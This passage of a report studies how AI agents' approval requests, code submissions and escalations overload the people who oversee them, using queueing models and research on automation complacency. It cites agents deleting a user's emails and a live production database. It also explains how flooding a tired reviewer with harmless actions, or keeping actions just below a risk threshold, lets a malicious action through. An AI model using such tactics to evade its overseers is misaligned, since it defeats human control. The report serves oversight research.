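# The Human Workload Created by AI Agents and Its Effect on Oversight

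## How agents' actions create work for people

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or submitting code. It works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and planning again, whereas a plain chatbot returns one answer to one question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop as the test of whether a system counts as an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts agents with older software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

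People often have to judge an agent's steps, or their results, as they come, because nobody has written out the steps beforehand. This judging is a large part of induced workload, the human work that an agent's actions create for its user, the user's colleagues or outsiders. Induced workload matters for safety because laws and company policies rely on people to catch agents' mistakes, and it uses up the time and attention they need to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. It also warns that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

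### One coding task, from instruction to merge

Most direct evidence about agents comes from software. One reason agents have advanced furthest there, according to Reid and colleagues, is that a computer can test code automatically and errors surface quickly. Software teams also had a formal process for checking changes long before agents arrived. A developer who wants to change a shared body of code opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it into the main version. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a process in which one or more colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines, wait for revisions and then accept or reject the result.

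Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a calendar program that sends reminders an hour late. The developer writes the instruction, asking for a plan first (one act), and approves the plan the agent proposes after reading the code (two). In what Anthropic's documentation calls Manual mode, the agent then stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Each stop is an approval request, in which the agent asks a person to allow or refuse one action. If the fix takes three edits and five commands, and each needs permission, the developer has acted ten times before anyone else sees the work. A colleague reviews the pull request and requests a change (eleven). The developer passes the comment to the agent (twelve) and approves three more actions (fifteen), the colleague reads the new version (sixteen), and somebody merges it (seventeen).

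This count depends heavily on settings. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model checks actions in the person's place. This removes most or all of the eleven approval requests in the example but leaves the other six acts.

GitHub, the website where many teams store their code, has its own agent, which stops for human approval later in the process. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, automated test runs on the agent's changes wait by default until a person clicks to allow them. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so a second person has to review the changes. The same bug fix, with one round of corrections, would take seven actions: the instruction, two clicks, two readings by the requester, one approval by a colleague and the merge. Since March 2026, administrators have been able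 to turn off the click requirement. Requiring the click slows feedback on the agent's work but protects passwords and other secrets that a test run may be able to reach, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

The settings in both products mostly save people clicks. Reading a change and deciding whether it is right takes far longer than clicking, and people who never gave the agent a task have to do some of that reading.

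### Who does the returning work

Agents create five kinds of work for people: answering approval requests, reviewing finished output, handling tickets and exceptions, dealing with replies from third parties, and fixing mistakes.

Approval requests fall almost entirely on the user, who, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is trying to get a job done while also checking that it is done safely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a developer makes dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Agents outside programming also stop often for human input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

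When colleagues review finished output, an agent can shift work from the person who wanted the output to the person who checks it. Someone who wrote a change by hand could usually explain it. In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a large multinational software company, 49% said they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for what such a submission lacks: the reasons for the change, evidence that somebody validated it, and a person who will answer for it later. The reviewer must supply these or return the submission. Not every submission has this debt. Rahman's respondents reported little difference when a trusted person clearly owned the agent's output, and more of Newman's respondents said that authors had become better at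 acting on review comments than said they had become worse.

An agent that processes invoices or answers customers will meet cases it cannot settle. Passing such a case to a person for a decision is called escalation. The resulting tickets and exceptions go to the user in a small office, or to a support team in a large firm. Foster describes deciding when to escalate as balancing the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent continue alone. Coding agents also escalate. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has the agent go back to asking the user if the checking model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It is hard to guess how much work escalation will create from an agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked unaided. To reach the same reliability target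 of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

When an agent contacts third parties, it creates work for them first and then for the user. If an agent emails forty suppliers for a quotation, forty people who never chose to use it have to deal with a message, and the user then has to read the replies. Online services face a similar burden because, as Foster notes, a service built for human users may be designed for requests that arrive at human speed. Anyone may propose changes to open-source software, so the volunteers who maintain it have more to review when a stranger's agent sends them a pull request. Of the 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 60.7% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

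When agents make mistakes, people have to repair the damage at times they didn't choose. Reid and colleagues mention an agent that deleted all the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched, and a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database. The first loss fell on the user, while losing a production database can affect every customer whose records it held. Less dramatic repairs are probably much more common. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after adding the code. Nobody knows how much of this work there is, because firms have little wish to publish their failures and, as Reid and colleagues observe, the public record consists mainly of the dramatic ones.

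### Why the load grows

Code review used to keep pace with code without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior could write, as *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. They have made changes easy to produce, but checking a change takes about as much effort as before.

The second cause is that one person can run many agents. If a proper check takes half an hour, a developer who writes two changes a day by hand creates an hour of review a day for colleagues. With five agents each finishing two changes a day, the same developer creates five hours. Agents can also run outside working hours. Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning.

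Both records and surveys show that the review workload has grown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load on each reviewer doubled at one mid-sized company. In Rahman's survey, 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review. In Newman's, 56% said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier.

Saving work at one stage can add work at the next. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than others. People who choose auto mode may well have been more productive already. But if the setting causes even part of the difference, it gives other people more pull requests to read while saving its users clicks.

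Growth in output need not mean overload, because people who write less code have more time to review it, and AI can help them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% that it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because people with the longest queues are more likely to use it. Automated checking also produces output that people have to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. GitHub (2026) has since extended that reviewer to changes written by bots, including its own agent.

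Reid and colleagues fear that the volume of agents' activity will overwhelm reviewers' attention, a result they call oversight saturation. Some reviewers develop automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, and others approve repeated requests by reflex. The researchers argue that saturation can persist unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure gets through. They rely largely on research into earlier kinds of automation, so their claim about agents is a prediction. Testing it requires a way to measure the quality of oversight.

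### Measuring the quality of oversight

Coverage is the share of items that a person looks at, and depth is how closely the person looks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers workable measures of both for code. It measures coverage as the share of merged pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. It measures depth as the number of human comments per thousand lines changed, counting at most 20 comments per reviewer per pull request. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may leave none.

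The detection rate, the share of bad items that the reviewer catches, comes closest to measuring what oversight is for. It can seldom be calculated from ordinary records, because no one lists the bad items that reviewers miss. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known failures in the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal load.

Delay is how long an item waits for a decision, and its measured length depends heavily on the starting point. He and colleagues record the time from the first commit to the close of the pull request, and also from the first human review to the close. The second measure excludes the wait for that first review, which might be the first part of the delay to grow when a team is overloaded.

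A team under pressure can keep coverage at 100% by skimming, or keep reviewing in depth and let the queue lengthen. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. In the paper's model, which involved no human reviewers, the second guard gives far more coverage but a worse outcome, because routine referrals use up attention needed for the dangerous action.

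Companies often have easier access to another number, the approval rate, which is the share of all requests, safe or dangerous, that people approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and infers that many are clicking by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show it. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and has an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer with a 97% rate refuses 30, which could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

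| Reviewer | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Overcautious but sharp | 20 | 10 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only the wrong ones | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A reviewer cannot catch more dangerous requests than they refuse, so the approval rate limits how many they could have caught. A reviewer who approves 99.5% of 1,000 requests refuses five, so at least five of the ten dangerous requests get through. At 97%, the reviewer refuses thirty, which could include all ten. Working out the minimum number missed also requires knowing how many requests were dangerous, which a log of approvals does not record.

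Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people do push back on some things, though plans may simply be wrong, or not to the user's taste, more often than single commands. In the company's experiment with a planted dangerous command, 13.6% of testers caught it. That is better evidence because the experimenters knew the command should be rejected.

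Mathematical models of overloaded reviewers and older research on alerts, automation and email bear on whether oversight gets worse as agents create more work for people. Evidence on agents themselves includes controlled experiments on approvals, records from firms and code repositories, surveys, and case reports from people who received agents' output without asking for it.

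## What mathematical models predict about overloaded reviewers

Researchers can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate what happens when agents send a reviewer more work. The results depend on assumptions about how items arrive, how long reviewers spend on each one and whether reviewers tire, and these assumptions may not hold for real reviewers.

### One reviewer and one queue

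In the simplest model, an average of λ items arrive each hour and a single reviewer can finish μ an hour. Utilisation, ρ, is λ/μ. If ρ is below 1, the average item spends 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and being read. If ρ is 1 or more, the backlog keeps growing and there is no long-run average.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer never stops while work is waiting, that nobody withdraws an item, and that the arrival and reading rates stay constant long enough for the queue to reach a steady state.

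A reviewer who spends six minutes on an average item can review 10 items an hour, so μ is 10. If eight items arrive an hour, utilisation is 80% and the average item takes 1/(10 − 8) hours, or half an hour, to clear. If arrivals rise by 23%, a figure from Chen and Stratton's study of companies that adopted coding agents, the reviewer receives 9.84 items an hour and utilisation reaches 98.4%. The average item then takes 1/(10 − 9.84) hours, or 6.25 hours, to clear, and the average number of items in the system rises from 4 to about 62.

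The delay grows so much because it depends on spare capacity. The reviewer used to have room for two more items an hour and now has room for 0.16. A 25% rise would have left no room. But 6.25 hours is a long-run average, and the queue would take hundreds of working hours to approach it. A team that was busy for only a fortnight would see a much smaller delay.

Teams can respond to the extra work by accepting delay, adding capacity or giving each item less scrutiny. Returning the average delay to half an hour requires finishing 11.84 items an hour. A second full-time reviewer would cut the average delay to about eight minutes, though each reviewer would then be idle about half the time. The original reviewer could also reach half an hour alone by cutting average reading time from 6 minutes to about 5.1, but measures of coverage and delay would not reveal the reduced scrutiny. Teams can combine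 these responses. He and colleagues found longer delays, more automated review and thinner human review at the same company.

Less scrutiny can also mean leaving some items unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers an institution that caps its total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. If demand grows at a constant percentage rate and the backlog has to stay within bounds, the share of demand that people review must fall towards zero at the same rate. If demand grew by 23% a year, a team that could just keep up at the start would review about 36% of items after five years.

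Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, model an operator who chooses how carefully to do each task. The operator can work with high care, work with normal care or skip the task, and can also rest when overworked. High care earns a larger reward but takes longer and is more tiring, and every waiting task incurs a penalty. They found that the best choice depends on the length of the queue and the operator's mental state, and that high care is not always best. Skipping keeps the queue from growing indefinitely, but they advise designers to control arrivals so that the operator never has reason to skip. In such a model, checking less carefully can be the right response to the penalties chosen for delay and careless work, even for an operator who isn't lazy.

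### When faster tasks lengthen the wait

AI can also add capacity by doing work that people used to do. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, ask when this shortens the queue. Their team supplies C hours of attention per hour of calendar time, and tasks arrive at rate λ. A share x of the tasks goes to AI and people do the rest by hand, taking h hours on average. AI drafts cost people no time to produce, but a reviewer spends r hours checking each one. With probability p(r), an error escapes the check and comes back later as rework. The average human time for an AI-routed task is therefore

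a = r + p(r) × average rework.

Longer checking lowers p(r), but each extra minute achieves less than the one before, and some errors may survive any amount of checking. Across all tasks, the average human time is m = (1 − x)h + xa, and utilisation is λm/C. The average wait before the team starts on a task is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + s)/2 × m/C,

where s measures how much task times vary: it is their variance divided by the square of their average. Variation matters because one very long task holds up everything behind it.

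In the paper's main example, a manual task takes an hour on average and varies little (s = 0.10). A reviewer checks each AI draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts return for rework. The AI route averages 0.85 hours, a saving of nine minutes, but its times vary far more (s = 1.25). With C set to 1, the formula gives these times in minutes:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, AI | Wait plus work, manual | Wait plus work, AI |
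|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI lengthens the wait even though it saves time on the average task. Above that rate the team is so close to capacity that the saving outweighs the extra variation. In general, if u is the variation of manual tasks and v that of AI-routed tasks, AI shortens the wait only when

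(1 + v)/(1 + u) < (h/a)² × (C − λa)/(C − λh).

The left side measures how much less predictable AI makes the work. The right side increases as AI saves more time and as the manual team gets closer to capacity. In the example, the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.70 at 0.6 tasks an hour and 3.25 at 0.9 tasks an hour.

This result is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "When Faster Tasks Slow Down the Workflow", suggests. The waiting time excludes the time people spend on the task. When the table includes that time, the AI route is faster at the low and high arrival rates and about a minute slower in between. Rework that is rarer and takes longer could produce a larger slowdown, but the main example shows very little.

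The comparison holds arrivals fixed, which is a bigger limitation for agents. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI may make it easier for people to submit requests. If a team at 80% utilisation sent every task down the AI route, its utilisation would fall to 68%. Arrivals could then grow by about 18% before utilisation returned to 80%, and growth of 23% would raise it to 84%.

AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. Drafting speed is not part of this condition. In the example, a team working manually cannot keep up with 1.1 tasks an hour, and it has to send at least 61% of them to AI to bring the load below capacity. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even sending all of them is not enough. A team that applies this test also has to count rework done by customers or other departments. Otherwise, its records will understate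 the work AI creates.

The paper's other main result is a rule for how long to check each AI draft. A reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. Let K be the loss from an error that gets through review, κ the rate at which checking removes risk, and θ the loss from the delay that an hour of checking imposes on the rest of the queue. The rule that minimizes expected loss is to check only drafts whose chance of error exceeds θ/(κK), and to stop once the remaining chance has fallen to that level. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each.

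Bartolucci and Vivo modeled a case where drafts kept arriving at the same rate but more of them were risky. The threshold rose from 10.6% to 32.9%, so a draft that entered review with a 50% chance of error would leave with a 32.9% chance instead of 10.6%. The model's reviewers checked drafts less thoroughly just as more drafts needed checking, although they were neither tired nor careless. A firm that gave more weight to avoiding missed errors would keep the threshold lower and accept longer waits.

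In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) applies similar accounting to a simulation of whole software teams. Developers supervise agents and handle escalations, and spend their remaining time coding. Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone, while weaker agents brought no consistent advantage. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers in the lowest-cost teams spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs. The simulation assumes that AI code reviewers need no supervision. This may be too generous, because in the study described earlier, GitHub's AI reviewer was estimated to give maintainers more to review.

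### Approvals with a deadline

A late code review is a nuisance, but a late approval may be useless. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, models a group of c people who share one queue of escalated actions. The average wait is

wait = P/(cμ − λ),

where P is the probability that a new request finds everyone busy, which the Erlang-C formula supplies. With three reviewers who each handle ten requests an hour, 24 requests an hour produce an average wait of 6.5 minutes, and 27 produce 16 minutes. Adding a fourth reviewer at the higher rate cuts the wait to under two minutes.

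Besanson compares the wait for review with the reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If a bank can recall a payment for ten minutes, a reviewer who first sees it after sixteen minutes can only record that it was wrong. When the average wait exceeds the window, the reviewer is formally in charge but cannot change the outcome.

Comparing the average wait with the time allowed is too lenient, however. At 24 requests an hour, the average wait of 6.5 minutes is well within a ten-minute window, but in the same model 24% of requests wait longer than ten minutes before anyone opens them. The reviewer then needs another six minutes to read the request. A firm would do better to set a target for the share of decisions that people make in time.

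Besanson's paper uses the example of an agent that places purchase orders. The system holds any order of €50,000 or more and gives a manager 10 minutes to approve, change or refuse it. If nobody answers, the system refuses the order. Besanson derives this rule from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but the firm chooses the threshold and the time limit. A lower threshold sends more orders to review and lengthens the queue, so the firm has to decide on the threshold and staffing together.

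If the system refuses by default, an overloaded team blocks purchases instead of letting them through unchecked. If it approved by default, human control would weaken as the queue grew, and anyone who wanted a bad order approved could flood the reviewers with requests. But refusing by default also blocks legitimate orders. Agents may resubmit them and lengthen the queue, and managers may start approving orders without reading them to keep business moving, which the default does not prevent. The default also works only for actions that the system holds until they are reviewed. SARC allows some escalations after the agent has acted, and refusing at that stage has no effect unless somebody reverses the action.

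### When reviewers tire

The queue models so far allow for hurried reviewers, but most don't account for reviewers becoming less accurate as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* includes this effect and uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files, deliberately weighted toward hard cases. The author labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a guard referred every action at or above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer.

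This reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond C).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches half the dangerous actions by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th. Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard refers too few, it lets them through itself, and if it refers too many, the tired reviewer approves them. The best setting lies in between:

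| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The author simulated the fatigue rather than testing people. The slope of two points and the floor of 20% are assumptions, and the peak in safety below full referral follows from them. We can infer little about real systems from the levels in the table, because the scores separated dangerous from safe actions poorly on this set. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by referring nearly all the safe ones too. The labels are also open to dispute. When the author had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one 45.

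The same formula shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. If C is 25 and the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, and the malicious action then has about a 40% chance of approval. If the guard refers only 26%, the same 50 actions produce 13 reviews, and the reviewer still catches the attack. Against this guard, the attacker needs more than 100 harmless actions to have any chance of success and about 250 to have an 80% chance.

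Referring every action to a reviewer who tires does worse than referring fewer only if the reviewer doesn't read the riskiest actions first. When the riskiest come first, adding low-risk actions at the end can't undo any earlier catch. A team can sort a pile of finished pull requests by risk, but sorting is difficult when an agent is waiting for permission, because it usually needs an answer before it can propose its next action.

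A different fatigue curve would also move the peak. The paper credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated experts. In that model, accuracy rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve and does not recover until the next session. The three example curves level off at 50% to 70% accuracy. An expert who is still right 70% of the time when exhausted may remain more reliable than the AI on hard cases, so there is less reason to hold cases back. Finding the real curve requires experiments that measure how people's accuracy declines over a session.

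Fatigue can affect speed as well as accuracy. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models an operator whose time on each task depends on how busy the operator has been. The model is based on the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology, which says that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. The paper proves an upper limit on the rate of incoming tasks that any rule for releasing them to the operator can sustain, and gives a rule that reaches this limit. A manager who calculated capacity from a rested reviewer's speed could therefore set the workload too high.

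### Changing the assumptions

If reviewers never tired, the peak in *Oversight Has a Capacity* would disappear. A tireless reviewer in that model catches all 83 dangerous actions when the guard refers everything. The delays in the single-reviewer example would remain because they don't depend on fatigue.

Even if reviewers were perfect and never tired, there would be a reason not to refer every item to them when delay does harm. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) assumes reviewers like this and items that differ in risk. In its model, the best rule is to refer an item when the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes. Delay increases as the queue grows, so the rule then sends only riskier items to people. This matches Bartolucci and Vivo's finding about checking, although the two models describe the work differently.

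Wang and Rachev also prove that this kind of selection has a limit. Some items are too risky to leave to the AI under the firm's safety standard. If those items alone arrive faster than people can review them, no rule can both meet the standard and stop the backlog from growing. The firm then has to hire reviewers, accept fewer tasks or lower the standard. A firm can reach this limit suddenly, because a fall in the AI's reliability makes more items too risky to automate.

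When some items are riskier than others, a busy team benefits if it can tell which ones. Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation with ten tasks arriving a minute and five reviewers who could together handle six a minute (the paper prints 7.5). With a fixed threshold for referring tasks to reviewers, the rate of severe errors was 40.9%. A threshold that changed with the queue cut the rate to 4.7%, and one that also responded to changes in the AI's reliability cut it to 2.5%. The average queue under the fixed threshold was only 0.22 tasks, so much of the improvement probably came from giving work to reviewers who had been nearly idle.

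Their simulation assumes that the risk scores are informative. If the scores carry no information, a team that skips a third of its items will miss a third of the dangerous ones. The poor scores in *Oversight Has a Capacity* suggest that hard agent actions may be closer to this case. Attackers make selection harder still, since anyone who learns the threshold can design actions that score just below it. For this reason, Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random.

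Delays are longer when items arrive in bursts. A standard approximation replaces the (1 + s)/2 in the waiting formula with (b + s)/2, where b measures the variation in the gaps between arrivals and equals 1 for a Poisson process. If b were 4 in the single-reviewer example, the average time to clear an item would rise from 30 minutes to about 66 at 80% utilisation, and from 6.25 hours to about 15.5 at 98.4%. If items instead arrived at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly six minutes, none would wait unless more than ten arrived an hour. The steep rise in delay near full capacity therefore depends on irregularity in arrivals or review times, which does not change the limit of ten items an hour.

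Agents that work overnight are likely to create bursts of review requests. If they leave 40 items for 9:00 a.m. and each takes six minutes, the reviewer has only half a day's work but doesn't open the last item until 12:54 p.m. A burst may also be more tiring than the same work spread out. The fatigue formula in *Oversight Has a Capacity* has no term for rest, so it predicts the same drop in reliability for 40 reviews in one morning as for 40 with long breaks between them. If rest restores attention, the formula overstates the harm from evenly spread requests.

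## Earlier research on alert fatigue and the paradox of automation

The fatigue curves in these models are assumptions, but long before AI agents existed, researchers measured how people check machines in control rooms, cockpits, baggage screening and hospitals. Like people who supervise agents, most of their subjects had to catch rare problems among many normal cases.

### The ironies of automation

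*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem and is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to automate them away. They automate whatever they know how to, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks and often little support for doing them. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working, either take over or call someone more experienced.

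Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches may become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who must step in suddenly can't do that. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter load. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would never acquire them.

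Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can write down numbers without taking them in.

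Monitoring a computer's decisions would also be difficult even if the operator never lost skill or attention. A firm installs a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If the firm automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

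Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators can run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, but simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. The computer can work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

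Bainbridge argues from other people's studies, and some steps of the argument apply to agents better than others. Developers who review agents' code all day still practise reading code, though they may lose practice in writing it. Unlike a chemical process, a pull request also stays the same while somebody reads it. Checking decisions in real time is a more serious problem for a user who answers approval requests while several agents are running.

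### Trusting a system that usually works

Aviation researchers define complacency as failing to keep checking because one assumes, without good reason, that all is well. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for complacency in 24 adults using a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The software missed either two (87.5% reliability) or seven (56.25%), and participants had ten seconds to notice each one it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. The researchers had told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

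The two groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth, people whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability still had a low detection rate. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up. Within that group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven. Steady performance was enough to reduce checking, even when the software missed almost half the faults.

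*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do. Many users of agents do have other work, because they delegate a task to get on with something else.

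Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both beginners and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Telling staff to check an agent's work carefully is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

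### Looking for rare things

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they look at every item. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people give up each search sooner after many correct "nothing here" answers. Later studies also found the effect with driving hazards and medical images, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

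Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. A similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
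|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. People had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly. Users who click through approval requests may make the same kind of mistake, and giving them a few seconds to take back an approval might prevent some of the harm. But the volunteers spent less than three seconds per image on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the result applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

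Later evidence suggests that radiologists do miss more when disease is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months. About 1% of all the scans the specialists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. They also raised more false alarms in the session (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance. The share of cancers was not the only difference, since the readers knew the session was part of a study, but one would expect people to take more care with what they believed were real patients.

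Some kinds of danger can be much rarer than the overall rate of danger suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They have less at stake than professionals, but a reviewer who often sees agents delete files by mistake may still be poor at spotting an agent that sends a password to an outside server, if that happens once a year.

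Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering, filming them and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. In their own experiments, the researchers added extra images with known targets and told people afterwards where the target was. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images, and they found more of the real Ts with the extra images than without them. When people looked for two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the extra images. Planting bad items in the queue of a person who reviews an agent's work might therefore help them detect similar items but do little for others.

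### How clinicians respond to alerts

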